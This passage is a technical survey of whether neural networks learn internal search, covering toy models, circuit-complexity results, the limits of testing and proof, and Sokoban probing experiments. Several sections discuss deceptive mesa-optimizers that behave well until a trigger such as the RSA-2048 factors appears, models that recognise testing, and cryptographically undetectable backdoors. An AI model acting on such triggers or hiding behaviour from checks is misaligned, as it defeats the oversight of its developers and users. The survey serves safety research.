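The 2019 paper doesn't put numbers into the formula. As an illustration, take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a ceiling of 100, where the search ability uses up all of the training. A ban on search sets x to 0 and leaves P/N bits for each instance.

| N | Best x | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search | Loss from the ban | Extra training needed to make up the loss |
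|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 20% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 900% |

With ten instances, banning search would make little difference to a developer, but with a thousand, the developer would have to train ten times as long as a competitor who allowed search to reach the same result.

The percentages measure bits, which do not translate directly into performance. Losing 25 bits leaves a set of policies about 34 million times as large, but many of those policies may be nearly as good as the best one. The results also depend on f. With f(x) = x², the first bit of search takes very few bits to build, so some search is worthwhile however few instances there are. A real search algorithm probably also needs a fixed number of bits at the start, because a large part of it may have to be in place before it helps at all.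 If it needs 2,500 bits on top of x², search is worthwhile only when N is above 100, and banning it loses no bits below that.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The main simplifications are:

- Every instance needs a completely distinct policy. If one rule solves most of the mazes, such as keeping a hand on the left wall, then tuning for one maze helps with the others and N overstates the diversity.
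- N has a definite value. In practice it depends on how finely one divides the environment, for example when all instances share their broad features but differ at random in the details.
- The cost of a search ability does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they concede that the cost won't be completely independent.
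- A bit of search is worth as much as a bit of tuning. This requires the network to predict correctly what its options would lead to, and a search based on bad predictions can settle on a terrible option.
- The network can search as much as training has equipped it to. Really, the computing power available when the network runs also limits x.
- Training finds the best x, although gradient descent may never reach it through small improvements.

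Several of these make search look more useful than it is, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Narrow tasks and built-in search

One way to keep N small is to build many narrow AI services that together do the work of one general system. Hubinger and colleagues think this might remain competitive, but under the model, it seems to depend on how narrow each service is. A service that books flights for anyone in any circumstances may still have to handle thousands of instances.

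Restricting a network to a narrow topic may also fail to prevent internal search if the task involves people. Humans often pursue goals by weighing options, so a network that predicts them well probably has to represent that process, and it could reuse the same computation to weigh options of its own. The risk extends to tasks that never mention people, because a network trained on human writing can benefit from modelling the writers. If this is right, restricting the task is unlikely to prevent search in language models.

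Developers could instead write the search themselves and have the network learn only the objective or the heuristics. In 2019 the best programs for Go, chess and shogi used a hand-written tree search guided by a trained network. A built-in search reduces the benefit of learning another, and developers know where it is and can train its objective directly. But this design would still violate a ban on all search, and the learned objective may still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

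### Short programs and fast programs

Restricting the task may not prevent search if training also favours networks with short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single long maze. A list of every turn would solve the maze but would be long, whereas a procedure for finding a path through any maze takes only a few lines. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it may produce a network that can solve all mazes by search, even though it has seen only one. The task-diversity model gives almost no reason to expect search here, because N would be 1.

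The pressure toward simplicity has several sources. Developers often penalize large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and a network of limited size has to compress whatever it learns. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty.

A penalty on running time discourages search, which takes time whenever the network runs, and favours heuristics that training works out in advance. In the toy model, suppose training subtracts a penalty of c for each bit of search, with f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 as before. The best x, when it is below the ceiling, falls from N/2 to (1 − c)N/2. With 100 instances, a penalty of 0.5 halves the search from 50 bits to 25 and lowers the total optimization per instance by only 5%. With 1,000 instances, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 before it reduces search at all. A mild penalty would therefore have the least effect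 when there are many instances, which is when the case for search is strongest.

Penalising running time also tends to favour mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-aligned, meaning that their objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. Such an objective often takes less computation to pursue. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, this child would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. A penalty on running time may therefore make mesa-optimizers rarer but also make those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective. Selecting for short descriptions seems worse on both counts, since it favours search and also simple objectives, most of which are not the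 intended one.

### The minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues speculate that if selecting for speed discourages search, selecting for speed as hard as possible might eliminate it. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

The intuition is clearest for deception. A deceptive program has to work out whether it is still in training and whether it should behave well for now. During training both answers are always yes, so a program that behaves well without checking gives the same outputs with less computation. Christiano, who posed the problem, suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem does not involve deception.

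Hubinger argues against this hope in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* with a conditional argument:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image using these training examples", where people themselves resort to machine learning.
2. On at least one task in the set, the policy that the circuit finds is deceptive.
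3. Someone can merge the whole set into a single task, which begins in one of the original tasks at random and never moves to another.
4. Doing well on the merged task is the same requirement as doing well on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
5. The merged task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The problem is that the fastest way to search for a policy need not find the fastest policy. Training selects for speed in the outer circuit, but this doesn't select for speed in the policies that the circuit searches over. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves open whether another training objective could solve it.

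The merging step is sound, but the argument depends almost entirely on its first two premises. As a commenter points out, the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. The first premise already contradicts the 2019 conjecture, because a circuit that searches for a policy by its score is a mesa-optimizer. The argument is therefore most useful for explaining how a fast circuit could be deceptive if fast circuits sometimes search.

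Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuits use search. The commenter argues that people use machine learning to classify images because they can't write the classifier themselves, but the smallest circuit needn't be one that anyone could find. It could contain the right policy directly, or branches that identify the task and apply the right policy to it. Hubinger replies that stored answers also take up gates. A table listing the lowest point of each of a huge number of curves would be enormous, and a short procedure that finds the point, such as gradient descent, would be smaller. The commenter concedes the point about lookup tables but still expects good problem-specific heuristics to beat a general search.

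Neither side has a proof. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on running time can't be the whole solution, though it may be part of one.

### Whether gradient descent selects for search

Critics of the compression argument say that ordinary training doesn't select for short programs strongly enough to produce search. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarcer than the computer's. If only length mattered, a good way to sort a list would be to shuffle it repeatedly until it happened to be in order. But a network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory for intermediate results, and training adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within those limits. Layers used for search can't be used for better heuristics. AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players without built-in tree search, so playing a complicated game well doesn't obviously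 require it.

This is a good reason not to treat search as the default, but it doesn't prove that search won't appear. The fixed budget only limits how much a network can compute, so if its heuristics leave some layers idle, using those layers to search takes nothing away from the heuristics. Some tasks also offer heuristics very little to exploit. In one hypothetical game, players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic hash scrambles the whole string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. The hash destroys any useful pattern, so it is hard to see how a player could do well without trying out continuations. Mazes with random layouts are a milder case, and the critics accept that training might produce search there.

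The two sides disagree partly because they define search differently. The critics use a narrow definition and point out that a person solving a problem may consider only a few dozen candidates. Their opponents use a broad one, which also covers methods that work mostly by analogy and by breaking a problem into parts. Limited computing power is a strong argument only against search in the narrow sense. The critics also accept that gradient descent may well produce controllers that pursue goals without search. Experimenters have since found planning in some trained networks, so the critics' claim can hold at most as a tendency.

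### What fixed depth rules out

A stricter approach would be to give the network too few layers to search. Complexity theory does limit what a transformer with few layers can compute. Each layer performs one round of computation on all input positions in parallel, so such a transformer can't carry out a long chain of dependent steps before it produces an output.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier results and sorts graph problems by the size of transformer that can solve them. If the number of layers stays constant as the input grows, a transformer of reasonable width can compute no more than a threshold circuit of constant depth, which is built from units like those in the XOR example. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved it, that such circuits can't solve every problem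 an algorithm with very little memory can solve. If they are right, no such transformer can decide for graphs of every size whether two nodes are connected.

A modest increase in depth removes this limit. Sanford and colleagues prove that transformers can solve connectivity if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's size. Roughly, a layer can join two known stretches of path into one twice as long, so twenty rounds of doubling cover more than a million steps. They also prove that narrow transformers need this much depth, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing.

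Sanford and colleagues use the term "search tasks" for a harder group of problems, which includes finding a shortest path and deciding whether one node can reach another along one-way links. They show that logarithmic depth is enough for these too if the network is much wider. The minimum depth for narrow networks is unknown. The term describes the problems and not how a network solves them, since a network could work out which nodes are reachable by multiplying matrices, without generating or scoring candidate paths.

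Depth limits are therefore a crude way to prevent internal search. They rule out perfect answers on arbitrarily large inputs, but a shallow network may still search a few steps ahead on small ones. They also remove abilities that developers want, because a network too shallow to follow a long path is also too shallow for other reasoning that takes many dependent steps.

### What training data adds

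A network deep enough to run an algorithm may still not learn it. In experiments by Sanford and colleagues, a transformer with 60 million parameters reached 98% accuracy on graph connectivity after 100,000 training examples, but a network can achieve high accuracy on ordinary graphs without following paths.

A transformer can score well on graphs like those it was trained on without learning a general way to tell which nodes are connected. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got a whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains of ten nodes. They had learned to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many links.

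Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer whose capacity they can calculate exactly. With L layers and no negative weights, it can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, but it fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1. Two layers are therefore enough for the nine-step chains in the test. The problem was the training data. Graphs within the network's capacity push the weights towards an algorithm that follows links. Graphs beyond it push them towards counting links, because counting still helps where the algorithm fails. When the team removed the graphs beyond capacity from training, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

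Developers might apply this result in reverse by including training problems too hard for the network, so that training favours heuristics over a general method. The network would then have the unreliability that Ye and colleagues were trying to fix. Their algorithm also amounts to matrix multiplication and does not generate or score candidates, so the result concerns whether networks learn general algorithms or shortcuts, and applies to learned search only by analogy.

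### Search in written reasoning, and look-ahead within the network

A network's depth limits how many serial steps it can compute for a single output. A language model that writes out its reasoning can read each step back and continue from it, so the total number of serial steps grows with the length of the text.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough for depth-first search if the network writes down each node it visits. Depth-first search follows links until it reaches a dead end, then goes back one step and tries another branch. The first layer gives each position information about what came just before it, which provides the network with the graph's links and its own past moves. In the second layer, one component gives a high score to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node it came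 from, so the network backtracks only when there are no unvisited neighbours. A single layer would need far more width or numerical precision. On densely linked graphs with N nodes, its size, measured by width and precision, must grow as N², compared with N log N for two layers.

Developers who keep a model shallow but let it write at length therefore move much of the search into text rather than preventing it, though they can at least look for it there.

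More layers let the network look further ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k ≥ 3, some transformer with k layers can check whether a neighbour leads to the target within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. Early layers record which nodes are one step away from each end of a link. Each further layer combines these records and doubles the radius they cover. The look-ahead is 5 steps with five layers, 129 with ten and 131,073 with twenty.

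These figures show what depth makes possible, but they are not an upper limit. They also don't mean that a twenty-layer language model plans 131,073 steps ahead, because the construction needs a width proportional to the number of nodes and a prompt that lists every link, while a chess player or a robot must generate possible positions as it goes. The look-ahead only tests whether the target is within reach, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest path.

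Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient descent can find the two-layer search. They fix the first layer, start the second from weights of a special form, and train on depth-first traces of one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. The trained network generalises to other graphs, and in their simulations it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations. The proof shows that training can produce a search procedure from worked examples of search, but it gives no reason to think that training would find search without them.

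### World models without search

Even if developers kept search out, a capable agent would still need some of what search uses, including a world model. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that general agents must have learned a world model, under fairly strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent can accept any goal from a large family of instructions with up to n steps, and that its chance of success on every goal is within a fixed fraction of the best possible.

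The proof recovers the environment's rules from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. An examiner lets the agent choose between aiming for at most k openings in the next 100 pushes and aiming for more than k. A competent agent aims for more than k when k is small and switches to at most k when k is near 70. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate of all the transition probabilities.

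The assumptions leave some room for agents without a world model. Richens and colleagues show that the result does not extend to agents competent only at one-step goals, which fits the idea that a myopic system needs less foresight. The theorem also does not cover a system that is good at some long tasks and very bad at others. Few real environments are fully observable, and no language model is close to optimal on every goal in such a family.

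A world model only predicts what an action would lead to, while a search generates several actions or plans and uses such predictions to choose among them. Instead of searching, an agent could have learned directly which action suits each goal in each state. The theorem can't distinguish these cases because the examiner sees only the agent's choices. Two agents that always choose alike yield the same world model, even if only one of them searches.

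## What tests and proofs can establish

Developers who try to keep an unsafe property out of a network can make weaker or stronger claims about the result, and testing a sample of inputs can't establish the stronger ones. Suppose a model answers customers' questions and must never reveal another customer's address. Its developers might claim that testers asked it a million questions and saw no address, which tests can support. They might claim that no question of up to 100 words can make it reveal one, which needs a proof or an exhaustive check. Or they might make a claim about its internal computation, for example that it runs no search for ways to please the customer. That claim needs a proof or an exhaustive check too, along with a precise definition of search.

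### How far clean trials go

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a simple model of testing. Each use of the network has the same unknown chance p of producing an unacceptable output, independently of other uses, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After the network passes n trials, the developers want to know the chance of at least one failure in m later uses.

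The chance of passing n trials is (1 − p)^n. Updating the uniform prior on n passes gives p the probability density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that all m later uses go well is the average of (1 − p)^m under that density:

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

The chance of at least one failure is therefore m/(n + m + 1). By the same method, the chance of two or more failures is m(m − 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)), which matters if the developers can recover from a single failure. For a million clean trials, the results are:

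| Later uses (m) | At least one failure | At least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 98% |

Testing of this kind is reassuring only if the network will be used much less after release than it was in the trials. Such testing may suit a system that makes a few important decisions a year, but not a popular chatbot.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so it implies that the network will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough. Suppose the developers instead start with a 50% belief that the network can never fail, and spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After n clean trials, the chance that it can fail at all is 1/(n + 2), or about one in a million after a million trials, however much the network is used afterwards. The developers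 can't use the trials to choose between these priors, because both calculations use the same trials.

The sampling bound holds fairly well for a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose a deceptive model can't tell trials from deployment, and picks the failure rate p that maximises its chance of passing every trial and then misbehaving at least once. That chance is (1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^m), which is highest when (1 − p)^m = n/(n + m). If the model passes, its chance of misbehaving later is m/(n + m), almost the same as before.

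### When a model can recognise deployment

The calculation assumes that the trials and the later uses come from the same distribution. Hubinger illustrates how this can fail with an example from Christiano. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published the factors when Hubinger wrote in 2019. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but testers can't produce such an input without factoring the number. If someone later publishes the factors, they may well turn up in the model's input.

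No number of clean trials before publication can show how this model will behave afterwards, because none of them could contain the trigger. The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to recognise than to produce. Simpler signals may also work. For example, a model that has read a lot of web text may be able to infer the date, and could change its behaviour on a date later than its training. Auditors of language models face a related problem when models recognise that they are being tested.

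Christiano's proposed remedy, which Hubinger develops further, is to let testers describe an input instead of producing it. Such a description, or pseudo-input, might be "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates how likely a matching input is to appear in deployment and how likely the model would be to misbehave on it, then multiplies the two probabilities to get the risk from that trigger. The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to estimate the second probability from the model's internals. The remedy therefore relies on examining the model's mechanism instead of testing its behaviour, and it depends on how well the overseer can understand that mechanism.

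### Rice's theorem and the form of a program

A proof could cover inputs that nobody can produce, but Rice's theorem (1951) limits what general methods of proof can do. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

A perfect checker for behaviour could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints a forbidden word. The new program prints the word only if P stops, so a perfect checker for the word would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no perfect checker exists.

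Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. They call a property extensional if it belongs to the function the network computes, such as robustness to small changes in the input. Properties of the algorithm, such as running time, are intensional. They show that if some networks have an extensional property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every network whether it has that property. The proof assumes idealised networks that have unlimited memory, use exact fractions and may run forever, and it does not rule out checkers for restricted classes of networks. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) discusses the theorem's consequences for traits such as being intelligent and moral, and also cautions that the theorem does not rule out settling particular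 cases.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover the form of a program, and some mechanism-defined targets are easier to check. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program contains an if-statement. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives another decidable example, whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. But it also points out that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs forever on some input, even though Rice's theorem doesn't directly address that question.

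Checking for learned search can be just as difficult, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever searches. Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then searches for a good chess move. It reaches the search only if P stops, and no algorithm can decide for every P whether it stops. Developers could avoid this problem by banning any program that contains search code, whether or not the code ever runs. They could check for a fixed list of known search routines, but the check would miss routines written differently.

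### Finite networks and computational hardness

Rice's theorem does not apply to real networks because they are finite. A network with a fixed number of layers always produces its output after a fixed amount of computation, and a computer stores the network's inputs with limited precision, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Developers could in principle test every input, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

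A better method than trying every input might exist, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any method is fast in all cases. Hemaspaandra and Rothe study counting properties of Boolean circuits, which are finite counterparts of programs. A counting property depends on how many inputs make a circuit output 1. Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including proving that a logical formula has no solution. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. Borchert and Stephan had earlier shown that every counting property that some circuits have and others lack is hard in at least a weaker sense.

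The result also applies to neural networks because simple units can act as logic gates, as in the XOR example. Anyone can turn a circuit into a network of about the same size, so a fast way to prove that a network never gives a certain output would also solve the circuit problem. Proving that a mechanism never runs can be just as hard when it operates only on some inputs. For example, a network could contain a search component that runs only when a circuit outputs 1, so proving that the component never runs would require proving that the circuit never outputs 1.

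This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, so some networks may be easier to check, and developers may be able to train networks that are easier to check than most. Researchers have built verifiers that prove properties of small networks over whole ranges of inputs, usually by bounding how much each layer's output can change. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes rapid progress in scaling these tools but says they are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

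### Planted behaviours that no feasible test finds

The RSA-2048 trigger relies on one number that has been hard to factor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result about backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let whoever planted them control a model's output. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, then sell those changes to applicants.

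They prove two kinds of undetectability:

- If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier. No efficient test will find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For certain simple training methods, including one that produces networks with a single hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from an honest one. These proofs assume that particular mathematical problems, which researchers have studied in cryptography and complexity theory, are hard.

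The second result also limits proofs of safety. If an efficient checker certifies only networks that small changes to the input can't fool, it must reject a network with a backdoor of this kind. But it can't distinguish that network from an honest one, so it must also reject nearly all honest networks from the same training method, even if they are perfectly robust.

All of this assumes a malicious trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose. The result gives no reason to think that ordinary training often produces behaviour this well hidden. The stronger result also covers only particular training methods, and not the training of large language models. Still, it shows that access to a network's internals can, in principle, be insufficient to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process, including the source of its random numbers, because the trainer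 in the stronger result departs from honest training only in choosing those numbers. This resembles Hubinger's proposal to check a network during training, though the aim here is to catch a dishonest company.

### Guarantees for a learner that imitates

Some guarantees about behaviour hold regardless of internal mechanism. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove several for a system that learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a human expert. The system keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it does the following:

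1. It selects the candidates with the highest weights. A parameter α sets the cut-off, and a smaller α lets in more candidates.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives it.
3. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose one candidate gives action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, while another gives A 40% and B 60%. The system does A with probability 40% and B with probability 30%, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. Now suppose a third candidate has predicted well so far but suddenly gives a harmful action C a probability of 100%. The other two candidates give C no chance, so the system won't do it. The third candidate gives A and B no chance, so the system won't do those either and asks for help.

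As long as the selected set also contains an accurate candidate, a treacherous candidate can therefore make the system ask for help but can't make it cause harm. The method prevents harmful behaviour without restricting what the candidates compute, so nobody has to define treachery or recognise search.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, if w is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, the chance that this model ever drops out of the selected set is at most α/w. They also prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). Finally, while the true model stays in the set, an event that the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause remains unlikely when the system acts. This last result requires that the world respond to an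 action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the system chose it.

They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency, where the system learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. With 531,441 candidate models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the system asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all candidates start with equal weight, the chance of losing the true model is at most about five in a billion. The bound on requests is useless here because it is about 2 × 10^50, while a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The bound on harmful events contains the same enormous factor, so in this example it is informative only for events that the demonstrator would essentially never cause.

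The guarantees also require the true model of the demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Gradient descent produces a single network rather than a list of weighted alternatives, so it is unclear how to meet this condition with it. Developers could train several networks from different random starts and act only when the networks agree. But networks trained in the same way may share a fault, and nothing guarantees that any of them is accurate.

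### Proofs built from an understanding of the mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, using a network's mechanism to prove something about its behaviour. The team trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the average accuracy is 99.92%. The team wanted proofs that take much less computation than checking every input.

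They first worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention component gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The network copies the number it attends to most. They used part of this structure to show that a network must be right on a complicated sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones with at most three different numbers. This shortcut guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about a four-millionth of the computation.

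Other proofs use more of the mechanism and reduce the computation by another factor of about sixteen, but they guarantee only about 70% at best, and some variants guarantee almost nothing. A mistaken account of the mechanism can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof assumes the worst possible behaviour from every part of the network it doesn't explain.

The same caution makes the method hard to scale. The unexplained parts of a network may have little effect in practice, but the proof has to allow for their errors all being in the same direction. In one case, this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up.

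Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs of this kind to compare explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained the networks' algorithm in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. With Wu and colleagues' explanation, 45% of their networks can be proved at least 95% accurate, and the proof runs three times faster than an exhaustive check. They also describe work on modular arithmetic by Yip and colleagues, who found that the hidden units approximate an integral and used this to bound the error with little computation.

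Each of these proofs required people to study a particular task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with one short list of features. At each layer, the proof must allow for errors in the crosscoder's description and for errors from the previous layer, which the current layer may amplify. If each layer could double an error, twelve layers could multiply it by 4,096. In a small model that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer but none for the whole model.

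Even a good accuracy bound does not prove that a behaviour never occurs. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, and a hidden trigger could be among them. Gross and colleagues' framework can handle other scores, so a developer could score each output by whether it is acceptable. But proving that unacceptable outputs never occur would require guaranteeing a perfect score, which worst-case allowances for unexplained parts make especially difficult.

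### What a proof of no search would need

A network's structure can be enough to prove that it doesn't search, as when it only looks up answers in a stored table. Limits on depth can also rule out some long computations. If the structure does allow search, the accuracy proofs above don't show whether the network searches, because they only cover its outputs.

A proof about search would need a definition of search that a computer can apply to weights and activations. One could start by saying that a network searches on a given input if its activations represent several candidate actions or plans and a score for each, and its output depends on which candidate scores best. By this definition, the network that picks the largest of four numbers arguably searches, because its attention scores the numbers by size and it outputs the largest. Requiring the network to generate the candidates itself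 would exclude this network, but it would also exclude one that scores a fixed list of dangerous plans.

The definition must also specify what it means for activations to represent a candidate. To prove that search is present, researchers need only find one way of reading candidates and scores from the activations and show that changing those candidates and scores changes the output, but to prove that search is absent, they must rule out every permitted way of reading them. If the permitted methods are very powerful, they could compute candidates and scores themselves from any record of the input, so almost every network would seem to search. If only simple probes are permitted, a network could search in a form that they can't detect.

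It may be more practical to prove that no search affects the output. Researchers could identify a small part of the network, confirm that it contains no search, and prove that the rest can't change the output by more than a small amount on a stated set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides some of the tools for this, using verifiers to find parts of a network with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs. Such a proof wouldn't rule out an idle search component, but it would address most of the reason for banning search, at least on the inputs it covers.

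For language models, researchers usually read features from a simpler stand-in trained to imitate part of the model, so a proof would also have to show that the stand-in is faithful. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that slight rewording can change which features the stand-in shows. In one example, a synonym replacement in a sentence about culture changed the active features from ones for growing a pathogen to ones for workplace culture. They used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its stand-ins, over sets of inputs that include such rewordings. The difference grew in later layers. Training one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest after rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part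 of the cause, since it changed its predicted next word for 21% of the slightest rewordings.

Verifiers can't yet propagate a set of inputs through all of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff therefore built a new set at each layer from the activations that reworded sentences produce there. Their guarantees for separate layers don't combine into a guarantee for the full model.

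## Experiments on networks that learn to search

Nobody can yet prove that a large network runs no search, but researchers can look for search in networks that probably need it, and alter the networks' activations to see what changes. The most detailed results come from experiments on agents that play a puzzle game.

### Sokoban and an agent with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and are ten squares by ten, including a border of walls.

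The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The version in these studies has three layers. Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. The agent runs the three layers three times before each move, and the channels carry information from one move to the next.

The agent is trained model-free, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. It receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off and 0.1 for every step. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The resulting agent rivals programs with built-in planners and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, but learned heuristics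 might produce the same behaviour, so later teams examined the network's internal computations.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with about 1.3 million weights and trained probes on its activations. One probe predicts, for each square, which way a box will next leave that square, if any box does. Together, these predictions form a plan for the boxes, and the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

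A probe can read information that the network never uses. The team therefore edited the activations just enough to make the probe predict a different direction, and checked whether the box then went that way. It did in 49% of cases on average. Many failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level. When the team tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits using a similar probe for the agent's own path rarely worked (7% and 21%).

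Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar study independently. By their criteria, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test whether the agent acts on its plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point the agent or box towards the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained, random probes.

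| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The two studies' findings about the agent's own path seem to conflict, but their methods differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at once in simple handmade levels, whereas the 2024 team edited only the current square in difficult standard levels.

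The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more anecdotal. In some levels, the decoded plan first follows an obvious route that is blocked, then changes to a longer one that works.

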